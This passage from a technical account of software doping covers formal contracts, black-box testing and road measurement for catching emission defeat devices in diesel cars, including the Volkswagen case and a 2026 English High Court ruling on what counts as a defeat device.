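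For the toy controllers, D'Argenio and colleagues use f(x) = x/2, which exactly matches how the honest controller's NOx rises with the throttle. The dishonest controller violates the contract as soon as the throttle passes 1. At 1.1, for instance, its NOx is 0.105 higher than at 1, but the contract permits a rise of only 0.05. The contract therefore detects gradual weakening that an ordinary 20 per cent tolerance could miss.

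This precision depends on having no random variation. When D'Argenio and colleagues let the NOx vary by 10 per cent either way, they had to raise the limit to f(x) = x/2 + 0.3. The dishonest controller would then stay within the contract up to a throttle of about 1.42, even if it had no random errors.

### Allowing for drivers who are early or late

In a doping test, a human driver has to follow a planned speed profile. European rules let the speed differ from the official cycle by up to 2 km/h and the timing by one second. *Conformance-Based Doping Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Dimitrova, Gazda and colleagues, reports that staying within the speed tolerance takes a very experienced driver. Small delays produce large differences in speed. A driver who accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared but starts two seconds late will be about 11 km/h too slow until the acceleration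 ends.

Robust cleanness compares speeds at the same instant, so a driver who follows the test cycle with a delay can easily exceed the input threshold κ_i. The tester then has to disregard the rest of the drive, and the car passes no matter how much it pollutes during that part.

Dimitrova and colleagues therefore allow shifts in time as well as in value. Their main tool is hybrid conformance, which has a time tolerance τ and a value tolerance ε. Two traces conform if:

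```
for every moment t₁ in one trace there is a moment t₂ in the other
with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ τ and d(value at t₁, value at t₂) ≤ ε
```

Two speed traces match if, for every moment in either trace, the other trace has a speed within ε of it no more than τ seconds away. To find the smallest ε that works, a program takes each moment in one trace, finds the closest speed within τ seconds in the other, and records the largest of these differences. It then does the same in the other direction and keeps the larger result. If τ is zero, the method compares speeds at the same instant.

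Dimitrova and colleagues applied this to a drive in a diesel Nissan NV200. The planned profile was the official cycle with a small wave added to the speed, never more than 5 km/h from the original. The car emitted three times as much NOx as on the official cycle, but the driver had been inaccurate:

| Time shift allowed (seconds) | Smallest speed tolerance at which the drive counts (km/h) |
|---|---|
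| 0 | 16.17 |
| 0.5 | 15.46 |
| 1 | 14.24 |
| 2 | 12.91 |
| 5 | 11.67 |
| 10 | 11.37 |

The contract allowed a speed deviation of 15 km/h. Under robust cleanness, the tester would have to discard the drive, and the violation would go undetected. With a time shift of one second allowed, the drive counts and the car violates the contract. The result is persuasive because the official rules already allow one second and the 15 km/h limit came from earlier work. Allowing more than five seconds barely improves the figures, because the remaining error comes from driving at the wrong speed, which a time shift cannot correct.

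*Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties*, which gives a later and fuller version of the theory, reports three more drives that exceeded 15 km/h without a time shift but counted with a shift of two or three seconds. Their emissions were 210, 226 and 301 mg/km above the standard. This evidence is weaker because none of the drives would have counted with a one-second shift, and the researchers calculated the necessary shifts from the finished drives. A tester who wants to accuse a manufacturer should choose the time tolerance beforehand. Otherwise, the manufacturer can reasonably object that the tester picked a tolerance that supported the accusation.

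Hybrid conformance tolerates shifts in the output but ignores the order of events, so it can match a trace in which emissions rise and then fall with one in which they fall and then rise. A stricter relation, Skorokhod conformance, lets time stretch or shrink a little but keeps events in order. It can still wrongly fail an untampered car. If the driver runs a few seconds late, the emissions will also be late, and even a slight extra delay in the engine could push the output past its time tolerance.

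The later paper handles this with synchronised retiming, which shifts the standard output by the same amount as the input before the comparison. The tester has to specify how input and output delays are related, and an unsuitable choice can make a doped system look clean. Retiming is unnecessary if the tester compares only the total NOx at the end of a run, as in the diesel experiments, because a single total has no timing to align.

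### Who sets the tolerances

Biewer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could publish the tolerances for each model, and perhaps advertise them, so that buyers could compare how robustly clean different cars are. Alternatively, authorities could set the tolerances in environmental regulations. So far the researchers have chosen the tolerances themselves.

Dimitrova and colleagues prove that a product that is clean under one contract remains clean under a contract with narrower input tolerances or wider output tolerances. A manufacturer would therefore want to compare as few drives as possible and permit as much extra NOx as possible. Publishing the figures might put some pressure on manufacturers, but only if buyers cared about them. An authority seems a better choice to set the tolerances, at least for pollution, where most of the harm falls on people who did not buy the car.

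Whether the toy controllers pass depends on the chosen thresholds. D'Argenio and colleagues set κ_i to 2, which lets the tester compare any throttle value with any standard one, and κ_o to 1. The honest controller's NOx can then differ from the standard by up to almost 1, and the dishonest controller's by up to almost 2. With κ_o anywhere from 1 to just below 2, the honest controller passes and the dishonest one fails. Below 1 both fail, and at 2 both pass. For real products, nobody knows in advance whether such a range exists or where it lies.

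Someone who wants to cheat can also use a narrow input tolerance to decide where the tampering should begin. If κ_i were 0.5, a controller that cut the dose only above a throttle of 1.5 would be clean by definition. Widening κ_i moves the boundary outwards, but the tester then compares drives that differ more for ordinary physical reasons.

The diesel researchers describe their own contract as very generous to manufacturers. The Nissan was certified at 60.8 mg/km, and the legal limit was 80. Under the contract, a car that emitted 60.8 on the official cycle could emit 240 on a drive close to it, three times the limit, and still count as clean. In one actual run, the Nissan emitted 316 mg/km and passed, because this was only 134 above its average on the official cycle. Such a generous tolerance lets some bad cars through, but it also makes a failure hard for the manufacturer to defend.

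That average of 182 mg/km was itself more than twice the legal limit. Cleanness compares a product only with its own standard behaviour, so a car that emitted 182 mg/km everywhere would count as clean even though it broke the limit. Testers therefore need to check emissions against the legal limit as well as test for cleanness.

### Contracts that honest products break

Some contracts are impossible to satisfy. Suppose a car emits 50 mg of NOx in a standard test at 40 km/h and 150 mg in another at 60 km/h. The contract allows differences of up to 10 km/h in speed and 40 mg in emissions. A drive at 50 km/h is within 10 km/h of both tests, so the tester can compare it with either. It must emit at most 90 mg to match the first test and at least 110 mg to match the second. Biewer and colleagues call such a contract unsatisfiable. Testing against it is pointless because every product would fail,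 so the first thing to check is whether the standard behaviour satisfies the contract.

Good behaviour can still violate a satisfiable contract, because the definitions use symmetric distances, which ignore whether emissions have gone up or down. If a car emitted 250 mg/km on the official cycle and 50 mg/km on a slightly gentler drive, the difference of 200 mg/km would exceed the 180 mg/km the contract allows, even though nobody would object to the lower emissions. A sensible tester would ignore this violation, but the formal definition makes no exception for it.

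Products may also have good reasons to change their behaviour. Barthe and colleagues give the example of a smart battery that stops charging when an unfamiliar charger supplies too much current, but accepts the same current from its maker's own charger because it has a safe way of handling it. Setting κ_i below the dangerous current would protect an honest maker, but also one who merely claimed that the current was dangerous, so somebody has to examine the claim. A contract should also not penalise differences smaller than the sensors can measure.

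The diesel contract's only input is speed. Two drives at the same speeds can differ in engine temperature or in the state of the cleaning system, and under the contract any resulting difference in NOx would be attributed to the car's software. The researchers reduced this problem by controlling the temperature and by comparing total emissions over the whole cycle rather than second by second. Using totals smooths out the effect of regeneration phases, but it could also hide a short burst of cheating.

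Harsh driving is harder to allow for. The researchers concede that physical effects might explain some of the extra NOx when they added a wave to the speed, but they consider increases by factors of 2.7 and 3.5 too high for a trustworthy cleaning system. This expert judgement is reasonable, but it is not part of the contract. The researchers also relied on automotive expertise to choose drives that would not put the engine under unusual stress.

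If software generates the test drives, the contract has to include the physical limits. For example, the input distance could include differences in acceleration as well as speed, so that the tester no longer compares a harsh drive with a gentle one. The tolerance would need to be set carefully, because the added wave changes the car's acceleration by up to about 0.7 metres per second squared, and a tolerance below that would exclude the drives on which the Nissan's emissions rose most.

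## Choosing and running tests that expose a switch

A contract defines how to judge two runs, but the tester still has to choose inputs. Engineers who test software methodically usually derive their tests from a specification, which describes what the product should do in every situation. An outsider testing a diesel car doesn't have one, so in their 2019 paper on doping tests, Biewer and colleagues build a substitute from the recorded official test and the contract.

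### A specification made from the official test

The method is to work out every behaviour that the contract would let pass. Take the toy emission controllers again, and suppose the official test used only two throttle readings: 0.6, which gave 0.3 units of NOx, and 1.0, which gave 0.5. With an input tolerance κ_i of 0.5 and an output tolerance κ_o of 0.3, the permitted outputs are:

| Throttle in the new test | Standard readings within 0.5 | Permitted NOx |
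|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 1.7 | none | anything |

At a throttle reading of 0.9, the output must be close to both standard outputs, so the permitted range is narrower. The untampered controller stays within the permitted range at every throttle reading. The tampered one emits 0.845 units at a reading of 1.3, which is above the permitted range.

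Biewer and colleagues prove that this set of behaviours is the largest that the contract allows. Every clean product stays inside it, however the product works internally, so a single output outside the set shows that a product isn't clean. The set also covers the absence of output. If a printer should have produced a page and nothing comes out within a fixed waiting time, the tester records "no output" and checks whether the contract permits that.

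The test itself is a loop, which keeps a history of all inputs and outputs so far:

```
repeat:
  either  stop and report "pass"
  or      choose an input, send it to the product, add it to the history
  or      wait for an output (or for silence), then
            if it is permitted after this history:  add it to the history
            otherwise:                              stop and report "fail"
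```

If an output is waiting, the algorithm reads it before sending another input. The tester fixes the length of the test in advance, because no program can compute the permitted set for endless runs. A test based on the European cycle consists of 1,180 speeds, one per second, followed by a single reading of NOx emitted per kilometre.

The algorithm is sound, meaning a clean product passes every test the algorithm can generate. A failure therefore proves that the product breaks the contract, if the measurements are right and the tester has recorded everything the product does in the official test. Recording everything is hard for a car whose emissions vary between official runs, although a generous output tolerance helps.

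Passing a test proves much less than failing one. The tester may have chosen the wrong inputs, or strayed so far from the official test that any behavior was permitted. Even a product that passed every possible test might not be clean, because no test can check the lower half of the definition. By the paper's own reasoning, the algorithm can detect only violations of the upper half, although the paper claims that, with long enough tests, it can detect any product that isn't clean.

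### Choosing inputs at random

The loop works with any way of choosing inputs, including pure chance. In his doctoral thesis, *Software Doping*, Biewer (2023) tried random inputs on a small simulation of an emission controller that contained Volkswagen's distance curves and emitted 50 mg/km on the official cycle. Software varied the speed at random every second. The simulated car was extremely likely to fail, and had a noticeable chance of passing only when Biewer cut the speed tolerance from 15 km/h to 4 km/h or less.

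Random inputs work well here because many drives similar to the official cycle take the car outside Volkswagen's distance curves. They would work poorly against the toy controller that misbehaves only at a throttle of exactly 1.25. They also can't be used on a real car, because no driver could follow a speed that jumps every second.

### Testing a van on rollers

The researchers ran their real tests on a Nissan NV200, a small diesel van with a 1.5-litre Renault engine. It reduces NOx by recirculating exhaust gas through a software-controlled valve. Recirculation can reduce performance, especially at higher speeds, so a maker has some reason to limit it outside the official test. The researchers put the van on a chassis dynamometer and connected a portable measuring system to its exhaust.

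The algorithm assumes that it can choose an input, look at the result and then choose the next. A human driver needs to see the coming speeds a few seconds ahead and will still miss some of them. On the official cycle, the driver was up to 9 km/h off the prescribed speed. The researchers therefore split the test into three steps:

1. Software generates the whole speed profile in advance, using a narrower speed tolerance than the contract's to leave room for mistakes.
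2. The driver follows the profile as well as possible while instruments record the actual speeds and emissions.
3. The algorithm replays the recording and judges the drive that took place instead of the planned one.

If the driver deviates more than the contract allows, the algorithm must report a pass. The software marks this pass "not covered" so that nobody mistakes it for evidence that the car is clean.

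The contract's tolerances were again 15 km/h and 180 mg/km. The researchers kept to the official gear changes, because a different pattern of gears can alter emissions drastically by itself. They altered the official cycle in four ways:

- **Stronger acceleration:** in each of the four city segments, one acceleration rose from 0.94 to 1.5 metres per second squared.
- **Added wave:** the speed at second t was the official speed plus 5 × sin(0.5t) km/h, but never below zero. This left the driver 10 km/h for errors.
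- **Reordered:** the three bursts of driving within each city segment came in a different order, while the faster out-of-town part at the end stayed as it was.
- **Driven twice:** the car completed the official cycle and immediately began it again with a hot engine.

The first two rows below come from the 2019 paper, where the official cycle gave 180 mg/km. The other rows come from Biewer's thesis, where the official cycle averaged 182 mg/km. For the reordered and repeated cycles, he compared each stretch of driving with the matching stretch of the official cycle.

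| Drive | NOx (mg/km) | Above the official cycle | Largest speed difference (km/h) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger acceleration | 204 | 24 | under 15 | pass |
| Added wave | 584 | 404 | under 14 | fail |
| Added wave, repeat 1 | 483 | 301 | 18 | not covered |
| Added wave, repeat 2 | 632 | 450 | 13 | fail |
| Reordered, drive 1 | 392 | 210 | 16 | not covered |
| Reordered, drive 2 | 316 | 134 | 11 | pass |
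| Driven twice, drive 1 | 382 in the second half | 200 | just under 15 | fail |
| Driven twice, drive 2 | 408 in the second half | 226 | 25 | not covered |

Driving errors decided three of the eight verdicts. Those three drives would have failed if the contract had allowed for timing errors. The first reordered drive shows how much the verdict depends on the exact contract. Biewer also judged the drive under a looser contract that accepted the official speeds in any order, and this time the drive counted and the van failed.

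A good test for a switch changes something the software might recognise while leaving the engine's work almost the same. Reordering the cycle comes closer to this than adding a wave, which made the driving harsher, so the reordered cycle gives stronger evidence even though one of its two drives passed. NOx stayed close to its official-cycle level in the city part, where the order had changed, but then rose sharply in the out-of-town part, which was the same as in the official test. Biewer thinks a physical explanation is very unlikely and that the maker very likely optimised the cleaning system for the official cycle.

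The 2019 paper attributes the van's high emissions on the official cycle to a lack of calibration and of the fine-tuning that manufacturers do before a test. An error in the set-up would weaken any comparison with the legal limit, but would matter less when comparing drives on the same equipment, as long as it affected them all in the same way.

Biewer calls the van doped, meaning that it violated the contract. He acknowledges that the contract is hypothetical, because no manufacturer agreed to it. The tests did not identify a line of code or a trigger.

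### Letting a program search for the worst drive

The researchers designed these drives by hand. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) replace the guesswork with falsification, an automated search for an input that violates a stated property. The search needs a number that shows how close each drive comes to a violation. For a single official cycle, this robustness score is:

```
R(w) = κ_o − |NOx on the official cycle − NOx on drive w|
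```

A positive score is the margin by which the drive satisfies the contract, and a negative score means a violation. If the contract allows a difference of 180 mg/km, a drive that emits 100 mg/km more than the official cycle scores 80, and one that emits 200 mg/km more scores −20. Similar scores exist for any property that can be written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time.

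The search tries to push the score below zero:

```
start with some drive w
while R(w) > 0:
  propose a new drive w′ by altering w
  p = exp(−β × (R(w′) − R(w))), capped at 1
  with probability p, replace w with w′
```

If the new drive has a lower score than the current one, p is 1 and the program always accepts it. If the score is higher, the program sometimes accepts it anyway. With β set to 0.1, it accepts a drive that scores 10 points higher 37 per cent of the time, and one that scores 50 points higher less than 1 per cent of the time. A higher β makes it accept such drives less often. If the program never accepted a higher score, it might get stuck on a drive that is worse for emissions than all its neighbours but still within the contract, and miss a real violation further away.

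This search can beat random testing only if the score falls as the tests get closer to a violation. With Volkswagen's switch it probably would, since a drive that leaves the distance curves earlier spends more time in the dirty mode and so scores lower. But the toy controller with the rare trigger behaves perfectly at a throttle of 1.2499, so the score doesn't guide the search toward 1.25.

The program considers only drives that stay within 15 km/h of the official cycle, because the score measures only emissions and could not guide the search back if the speed strayed too far. This restriction can occasionally hide a violation. Biewer and colleagues imagine a contract about fuel consumption and a car that wastes so much fuel on one drive that its tank runs dry. The car violates the contract early in the drive, but the program never proposes that drive because a stationary car cannot finish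 the cycle within the speed tolerance.

### Predicting emissions from recorded trips

The search needs hundreds or thousands of drives. At 20 minutes each, 3,000 European cycles would take about 1,000 hours on a dynamometer, not counting time for the engine to cool down between cycles. Rental companies usually forbid dynamometer tests, and manufacturers do not publish their simulation models, which an outside tester would have little reason to trust anyway.

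Biewer and colleagues therefore ran the search on a predictor. They first recorded ordinary road trips through the car's diagnostic port, noting the speed v, the acceleration a and the NOx emitted, n, once per second. To estimate the NOx for any other second of driving, they averaged the similar readings:

```
P(v, a) = average of n over all recorded readings (v′, a′, n)
          with |v − v′| ≤ 2 km/h and |a − a′| ≤ 2 m/s²
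```

Applying this to every second of a planned drive gives an estimate for the whole drive, even if the road trips do not resemble the planned drive.

The researchers tried the method on two Audi A6 diesels, one registered in June 2020 and its successor, registered in 2021. For each car, they set κ_o to the difference between the legal laboratory and road limits. The laboratory limit was 80 mg/km for both cars, and the road limit was 168 mg/km for the older car and 120 mg/km for the newer one. The program stopped after 3,000 attempts if it had found no violation.

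| | 2020 car | 2021 car |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted NOx on the official cycle (mg/km) | 86 | 9 |
| Permitted difference, κ_o | 88 | 40 |
| Highest NOx the contract permits | 174 | 49 |
| Predicted NOx on the worst drive found | 182 | 11 |
| Robustness score | −8 | 38 |

The paper lists the older car's limit as 172, but calculating it from the paper's own estimate and score gives 174. For the newer car, the researchers ran the search 100 times and never found a score below 38.

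The search found two cycles, but the researchers left driving them for future work, and nobody has reported doing so. The score of −8 therefore shows only that the predictor violates the contract, not that the car does. The predicted excess is also small, since the Nissan's emissions varied by 47 mg/km between runs of the same official cycle, nearly six times as much.

The predictor has more basic weaknesses as a way to find a switch. Its acceleration window is so wide that an estimate for a car accelerating at 0.94 metres per second squared, as in the city part of the official cycle, also includes readings from cars driving at a steady speed or braking gently. The researchers took their tolerance from the official test rules, but those allow a deviation of 2 km/h in speed, which doesn't justify allowing 2 metres per second squared in acceleration.

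The predictor also doesn't account for what happened earlier in the drive. A timer like the Fiat 500X's, or a switch that responds to total distance like Volkswagen's, can make a car emit different amounts at the same speed and acceleration, and the predictor would average those amounts.

Worse, the estimate for the official cycle also came from road trips. A car with Volkswagen's device would have spent most of those trips in road mode, so the predictor would give emissions almost as high for the official test as for the road, and the difference that reveals the cheat would largely disappear. Testers could reduce this problem by measuring the official cycle on a dynamometer and using the predictor only for the other drives.

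These weaknesses matter less if testers use the prediction to decide what to drive next, as Biewer and colleagues propose. Testers would drive the suggested cycle on a real car and judge the recording with the 2019 algorithm. If the car broke the contract, they would have proof; otherwise, they would add the new measurements to the predictor and search again. The newer Audi's score of 38 needs the same caution as the older car's −8, because it is the lowest score the search found on an approximate model and a real drive could score lower.

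### Searching for unfair scores

A scoring program answers almost instantly, so a tester can run the search directly on it, without a predictor. Biewer and colleagues illustrate this with an invented university whose software scores applicants to a computer science PhD programme. The software uses the ranking of each applicant's last university, their average grade and their standardised test result. An employee, Unica, must reject everyone below a certain score unless she finds a problem with the scoring.

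To help her, the researchers designed a fairness monitor based on func-cleanness, the definition in which the permitted difference in outputs depends on the distance between the inputs. There is no official test to supply standard inputs here, so the monitor starts from the real applicant and searches for an invented one whose score is out of line. For a real applicant a and an invented applicant s, the fairness score is:

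```
F(a, s) = f(d_In(a, s)) − d_Out(P(a), P(s))
```

The first term is the largest difference in scores that the contract permits for two people this far apart, and the second is the actual difference. The monitor searches for the invented applicant with the lowest F until its time runs out, then divides F by the permitted difference. A result of 0.5 means the scores differ by half the permitted amount, and −1 means they differ by twice the permitted amount.

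The monitor compares real applicants with invented ones. If it compared real applicants only with one another, it could detect unfair treatment only if a suitable person happened to apply in the same year. However, some invented applicants may be implausible, and Unica has to recognise when that makes a comparison meaningless.

The choice of f matters. An earlier definition of fairness, by Dwork and colleagues, limits the difference in scores to a fixed multiple of the distance between applicants. Biewer and colleagues show the drawback with a made-up hiring program that combines five marks, each between 0 and 1. Two applicants differ only in their skill marks, 0.20 and 0.19, and their overall scores are 0.53 and 0.50. The researchers consider this small difference in scores acceptable, but the distance between the applicants is only 0.0045, so the multiple has to be about 6.7 to permit it.

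A second program might give applicants with skill marks of 0.20 and 0.13 overall scores of 0.67 and 0.49. The applicants are 0.031 apart, so a multiple of 6.7 permits a difference of 0.21, which allows this much larger jump of 0.18. The researchers' function f uses a multiple of 8 for distances up to 0.01, 4 up to 0.1 and 2 beyond that, and adds 0.001 each time. It permits the small step but limits the second pair to a difference of 0.126, which gives a result of about −0.43. However, the limit halves just above a distance of 0.01, so the program can treat nearly identical applicants more differently than those who are slightly less alike. The researchers offer this function only as an illustration.

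In the university example, the monitor flags three of 4,096 applicants:

- Alexa has a score low enough for rejection. Her invented counterpart differs only in having attended the university ranked immediately below hers, yet scores well enough to stay in the running. Unica finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, which is not true of the other one, and suspects racial discrimination.
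- John has an average score, while his counterpart's is much lower. Unica looks at his record, which includes 13 per cent in the standardised test, and rejects him.
- Eugene has a top score and his counterpart an average one. Unica thinks the program overrated him, but he would have gone through either way.

The monitor shows that two scores are inconsistent, but a person has to work out which is wrong. Alexa's score was too low and John's was too high, so similar warnings lead to opposite decisions. Unica also has to consider whether the difference is justified, since unequal treatment is not always discrimination. If warnings are frequent or form a pattern, she should stop using the program until someone finds the cause.

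The monitor would miss many kinds of unfairness. It compares individuals, so a program that gradually marked down a whole group could satisfy the contract if similar applicants' scores stayed close enough. It also cannot detect unfairness that arises outside the program, such as an application form that represents someone badly. As with the cars, finding no violation does not prove that none exists, and Biewer and colleagues worry that a reassuring display could make people trust the scores too much.

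The researchers argue that the law may require such a tool where nothing else would make human oversight effective. They call their example a toy and do not claim that the monitor is ready for real admissions, partly because nobody yet knows how to choose a suitable contract. They also suggest limiting access to its results, because applicants who saw their invented counterparts could copy whatever had raised the score.

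## Measuring products in ordinary use and proving tampering

The tests described so far keep a car close to the official cycle. A tester can also measure the car on ordinary roads, where a commercial cheat is active most of the time.

A portable emissions measurement system, or PEMS, makes this possible. It is a set of instruments small enough to travel with the car. A probe draws gas from the tailpipe into an analyser, a flow meter measures how much exhaust is coming out, and a satellite receiver records speed and position. The amount of NOx follows from those readings:

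```
NOx in one second = share of NOx in the exhaust × 46/29 × mass of exhaust
NOx per km        = total over all seconds / distance driven
```

The factor 46/29 converts a share of molecules into a share of mass. Emission rules count all NOx as nitrogen dioxide, which has a molecular mass of 46, while the average for exhaust is about 29. If the analyser measures 200 parts of NOx per million and the engine emits 30 grams of exhaust a second, the car emits 9.5 mg of NOx a second. At a steady 72 km/h, it takes 50 seconds to cover a kilometre, so it emits about 476 mg/km, six times the current European limit for diesel cars.

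Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, and traffic, weather and hills make every drive different, so a small excess in emissions on the road is weak evidence of tampering, but Volkswagen's excess was very large.

### How engineers caught Volkswagen

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The ICCT knew that European diesels polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. It expected the American versions, which had to meet tighter limits, to do better, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe, so no one involved was looking for cheating.

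For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder, Besch and colleagues drove three cars over five Californian routes: a motorway, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a hilly rural road.

| Car | How it cleans NOx | NOx on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | NOx trap | 15 to 35 times |
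| Volkswagen Passat | urea injection | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | urea injection | generally at or below the limit |

The limit was 43 mg/km, so the Jetta emitted roughly 650 to 1,500 mg/km. The engineers also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, mostly on motorways, and its emissions stayed well above the limit.

Two comparisons made the road figures hard to dismiss. Both Volkswagens met the limit when they ran the official cycle on a dynamometer at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), so their emission controls worked. The BMW generally met the limit on the same kinds of road, which made it unlikely that the roads or the instruments were to blame. Still, the team did not accuse anyone of cheating, and its measurements could not have shown that anyone had.

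CARB and EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling the cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. CARB tested the update in May 2015 and found that it helped a little, but the cars still emitted far too much NOx on the road.

CARB's engineers then went back to the dynamometer and repeatedly drove the second phase of the American city cycle. An updated car injected more urea solution at the start, but not enough to stop NOx from rising as the drive went on. Unexpected driving conditions could hardly be the cause, because the car was in a laboratory and following part of the official speed profile. But a car that repeats one phase covers distance at a different rate from one that drives the whole cycle, and Volkswagen's distance curves are sensitive to that difference.

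None of Volkswagen's other explanations accounted for the results either. The regulators said they would not certify the company's 2016 diesel models until it could explain the results. In early September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a defeat device, and on 18 September EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars. Measurement had ruled out one innocent explanation after another, but it took a confession to establish the purpose. The regulators got that confession because they could withhold certification.

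### Official tests on the road

The EU introduced its own road test, called Real Driving Emissions (RDE), in stages from 2016. Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, an English High Court judgment on diesel emissions, sets out what counts as a valid trip:

- The car covers roughly equal shares of urban, rural and motorway driving, with at least 16 km of each.
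- The trip takes between 90 and 120 minutes.
- The average speed in the urban part is between 15 and 40 km/h, and the car stands still for 6 to 30 per cent of that part.
- The car spends at least five minutes above 100 km/h.
- The start and finish differ in height by no more than 100 metres.

The rules also exclude extreme driving styles. For each type of road, the tester takes every moment at which the car is accelerating noticeably, multiplies speed by acceleration, and finds the value that 95 per cent of the results stay below. With an average speed of v̄ km/h, up to about 75, this value may not exceed:

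```
0.136 × v̄ + 14.44   (in m²/s³)
```

At an average speed of 30 km/h, the ceiling is 18.5, which at that speed equals an acceleration of about 2.2 metres per second squared. A separate minimum prevents anyone from passing the test by driving unnaturally gently.

The first binding limit for NOx, in 2017, was 168 mg/km, which is the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km multiplied by a conformity factor of 2.1. Euro 6e, the standard for new diesel models since September 2023, sets the factor at 1.1 and the limit at 88 mg/km. It treats temperatures from 0 to 35 °C and altitudes up to 700 metres as moderate. It also allows tests between −7 and 38 °C and up to 1,300 metres, but the tester divides the emissions measured in those harsher conditions by 1.6.

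Such a trip would be much harder for software to recognise than the old cycle, because it is unclear whether a drive has the right mixture of roads until it is nearly over. But software can immediately detect conditions in which no valid test takes place, such as an altitude of 1,500 metres or an air temperature of −10 °C. Software could also look for the testing equipment, but under a 2016 EU regulation quoted by Cockerill, a car counts as having a defeat device if its emissions change because someone is collecting data from its control unit.

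Drivers can carry out a rough version of the test themselves. *RTLola on Board* (2021), by Biewer, Finkbeiner and colleagues, describes a phone app that reads a car's own sensors through its diagnostic port. RTLola is a language for describing calculations on data that arrive continuously. The conditions for a valid trip translate into it quite directly, along these lines:

```
urban_km = distance so far at speeds up to 60 km/h
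nox_km   = total NOx so far / total distance so far
warn if    time > 120 minutes and urban_km < 16
```

The app updates these values during the drive, so it can show the driver what the trip still needs. It costs far less than a PEMS and doesn't need an expert to fit it. But it depends on a factory-installed NOx sensor, which many cars lack and whose readings a dishonest manufacturer could falsify. A high reading would therefore be a good reason to borrow a PEMS, but a low reading would be weaker evidence that the car's emissions are low.

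### From a gap to a lawsuit

A high NOx reading on the road does not prove cheating, since a cold catalyst or a valve sticking with age could also cause it. For cars approved before road limits existed, a high reading was not illegal. Both sides in the English litigation agreed that manufacturers did not have to meet the emission limits outside the official test. Owners who wanted compensation therefore had to show that their cars contained a defeat device.

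About 1.6 million owners of diesel cars from many manufacturers tried to prove in court that their cars contained defeat devices. The court examined Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan first, using 20 sample vehicles. Experts restored earlier versions of the cars' software, studied the settings and tested the cars in the laboratory and on the road. The owners alleged roughly 40 different defeat devices, about seven of which supposedly detected when a car was being tested. Nobody alleged that any car contained the same device as Volkswagen's. The trial began in October 2025, and the judge, Cockerill, gave judgment on 10 July 2026.

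### What makes something a defeat device

EU Regulation 715/2007 defines a defeat device as an element of design that senses temperature, speed or some other parameter "for the purpose of" changing how some part of the emission controls works. The element must also make those controls less effective in conditions reasonably expected in normal use.

The owners relied mainly on the last part. They argued that the regulation exists to clean up the air, and that passing the test would be an empty formality if the manufacturer could then run the car differently. In the final version of their case, they argued that the manufacturer had to keep to the test settings in all normal driving, unless one of the regulation's exceptions applied. They also had a good argument from the exception for devices that protect the engine. That exception would excuse very little if only devices that detect tests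 were defeat devices, since protecting an engine does not require knowing whether a test is under way.

The manufacturers replied that the test has no fixed engine setting that a car could keep to on the road. In one Mercedes, the share of recirculated exhaust varied between zero and about 45 per cent during the official test. The test also averages emissions over the whole cycle, so a car can exceed the limit for part of it and still pass. Banning every increase in NOx on the road would therefore be stricter than the laboratory test. On the owners' reading, a device that cut recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point for a moment or two at −10 °C would be illegal unless an exception covered it, and nearly every diesel car of the period would have contained such a device. The manufacturers added that a rule carrying possible criminal penalties has to be clear enough for engineers to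 follow.

Cockerill thought some of the manufacturers' arguments would let them do almost anything as long as a car passed the test, but she mostly agreed with them on the definition of a defeat device. She held that such a device senses some feature of the test, or of its boundary, and that its purpose, viewed objectively, is to make the emission controls work better in the test than outside it.

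She added the boundary to close a loophole in Mercedes's proposal, which covered only devices that sense the test itself. A manufacturer could have evaded the proposal by choosing slightly wider conditions that were bound to include the test. She gave two signs of such a device: its settings lie close to the edge of the test conditions, and there is no good reason for them to start there.

A black-box tester can look for the first of these signs. Under the rules of the old European test cycle, the air entering the engine was never colder than 17 °C. If a tester cools a car one degree at a time and its NOx emissions jump at 16 °C, the threshold is suspiciously close to the test's lower limit. A jump at 4 °C would be much less suspicious. Exhaust measurements cannot show whether there was a good engineering reason for 16 °C.

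Even software that responds to preparations for a test may be lawful. Some of the cars sensed the drive that precedes an official test and emptied their NOx traps to start the test clean. The owners objected, but Cockerill held that this was not improper in itself. An official test needs to be repeatable, and without the emptying, the result would depend on how full the trap was. A manufacturer may also improve a car's test result if it already knows that the car would pass without the improvement. She warned that this was risky, because it looks very much like cheating if nobody checked beforehand.

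The ruling has weaknesses, some of which she acknowledged. It leaves the exceptions with little effect, as the owners said. The history of the wording also seems to me to support the owners' case more than she accepted.

The EU borrowed its definition of a defeat device from American rules, where the words about sensing a parameter for a purpose describe any auxiliary emission control, lawful or not. Under the American rules, an auxiliary control is a defeat device if it makes emission controls less effective in normal use and no exception applies. Cockerill gave more weight to the series of real cheats that had prompted the rules, including software in American trucks in the early 1990s that recognised the test.

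### What the court upheld

The manufacturers won on almost everything. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation*, a law firm's account of the case, reports that the court dismissed every allegation against Ford, Renault and Nissan, and all but one each against Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën. A few of the findings show how far purpose and measured effect can come apart:

| Device | Designed around the test? | Reduced effectiveness proved? | Defeat device? |
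|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes: coolant temperature setting | yes | no | yes |
| Peugeot-Citroën: split fuel injection | yes | yes | yes |
| Renault: cut-off at high torque | no | yes | no |
| Nissan: cut-off at high torque | no | yes | no |
| Mercedes: urea dosing | not alleged | no | no |

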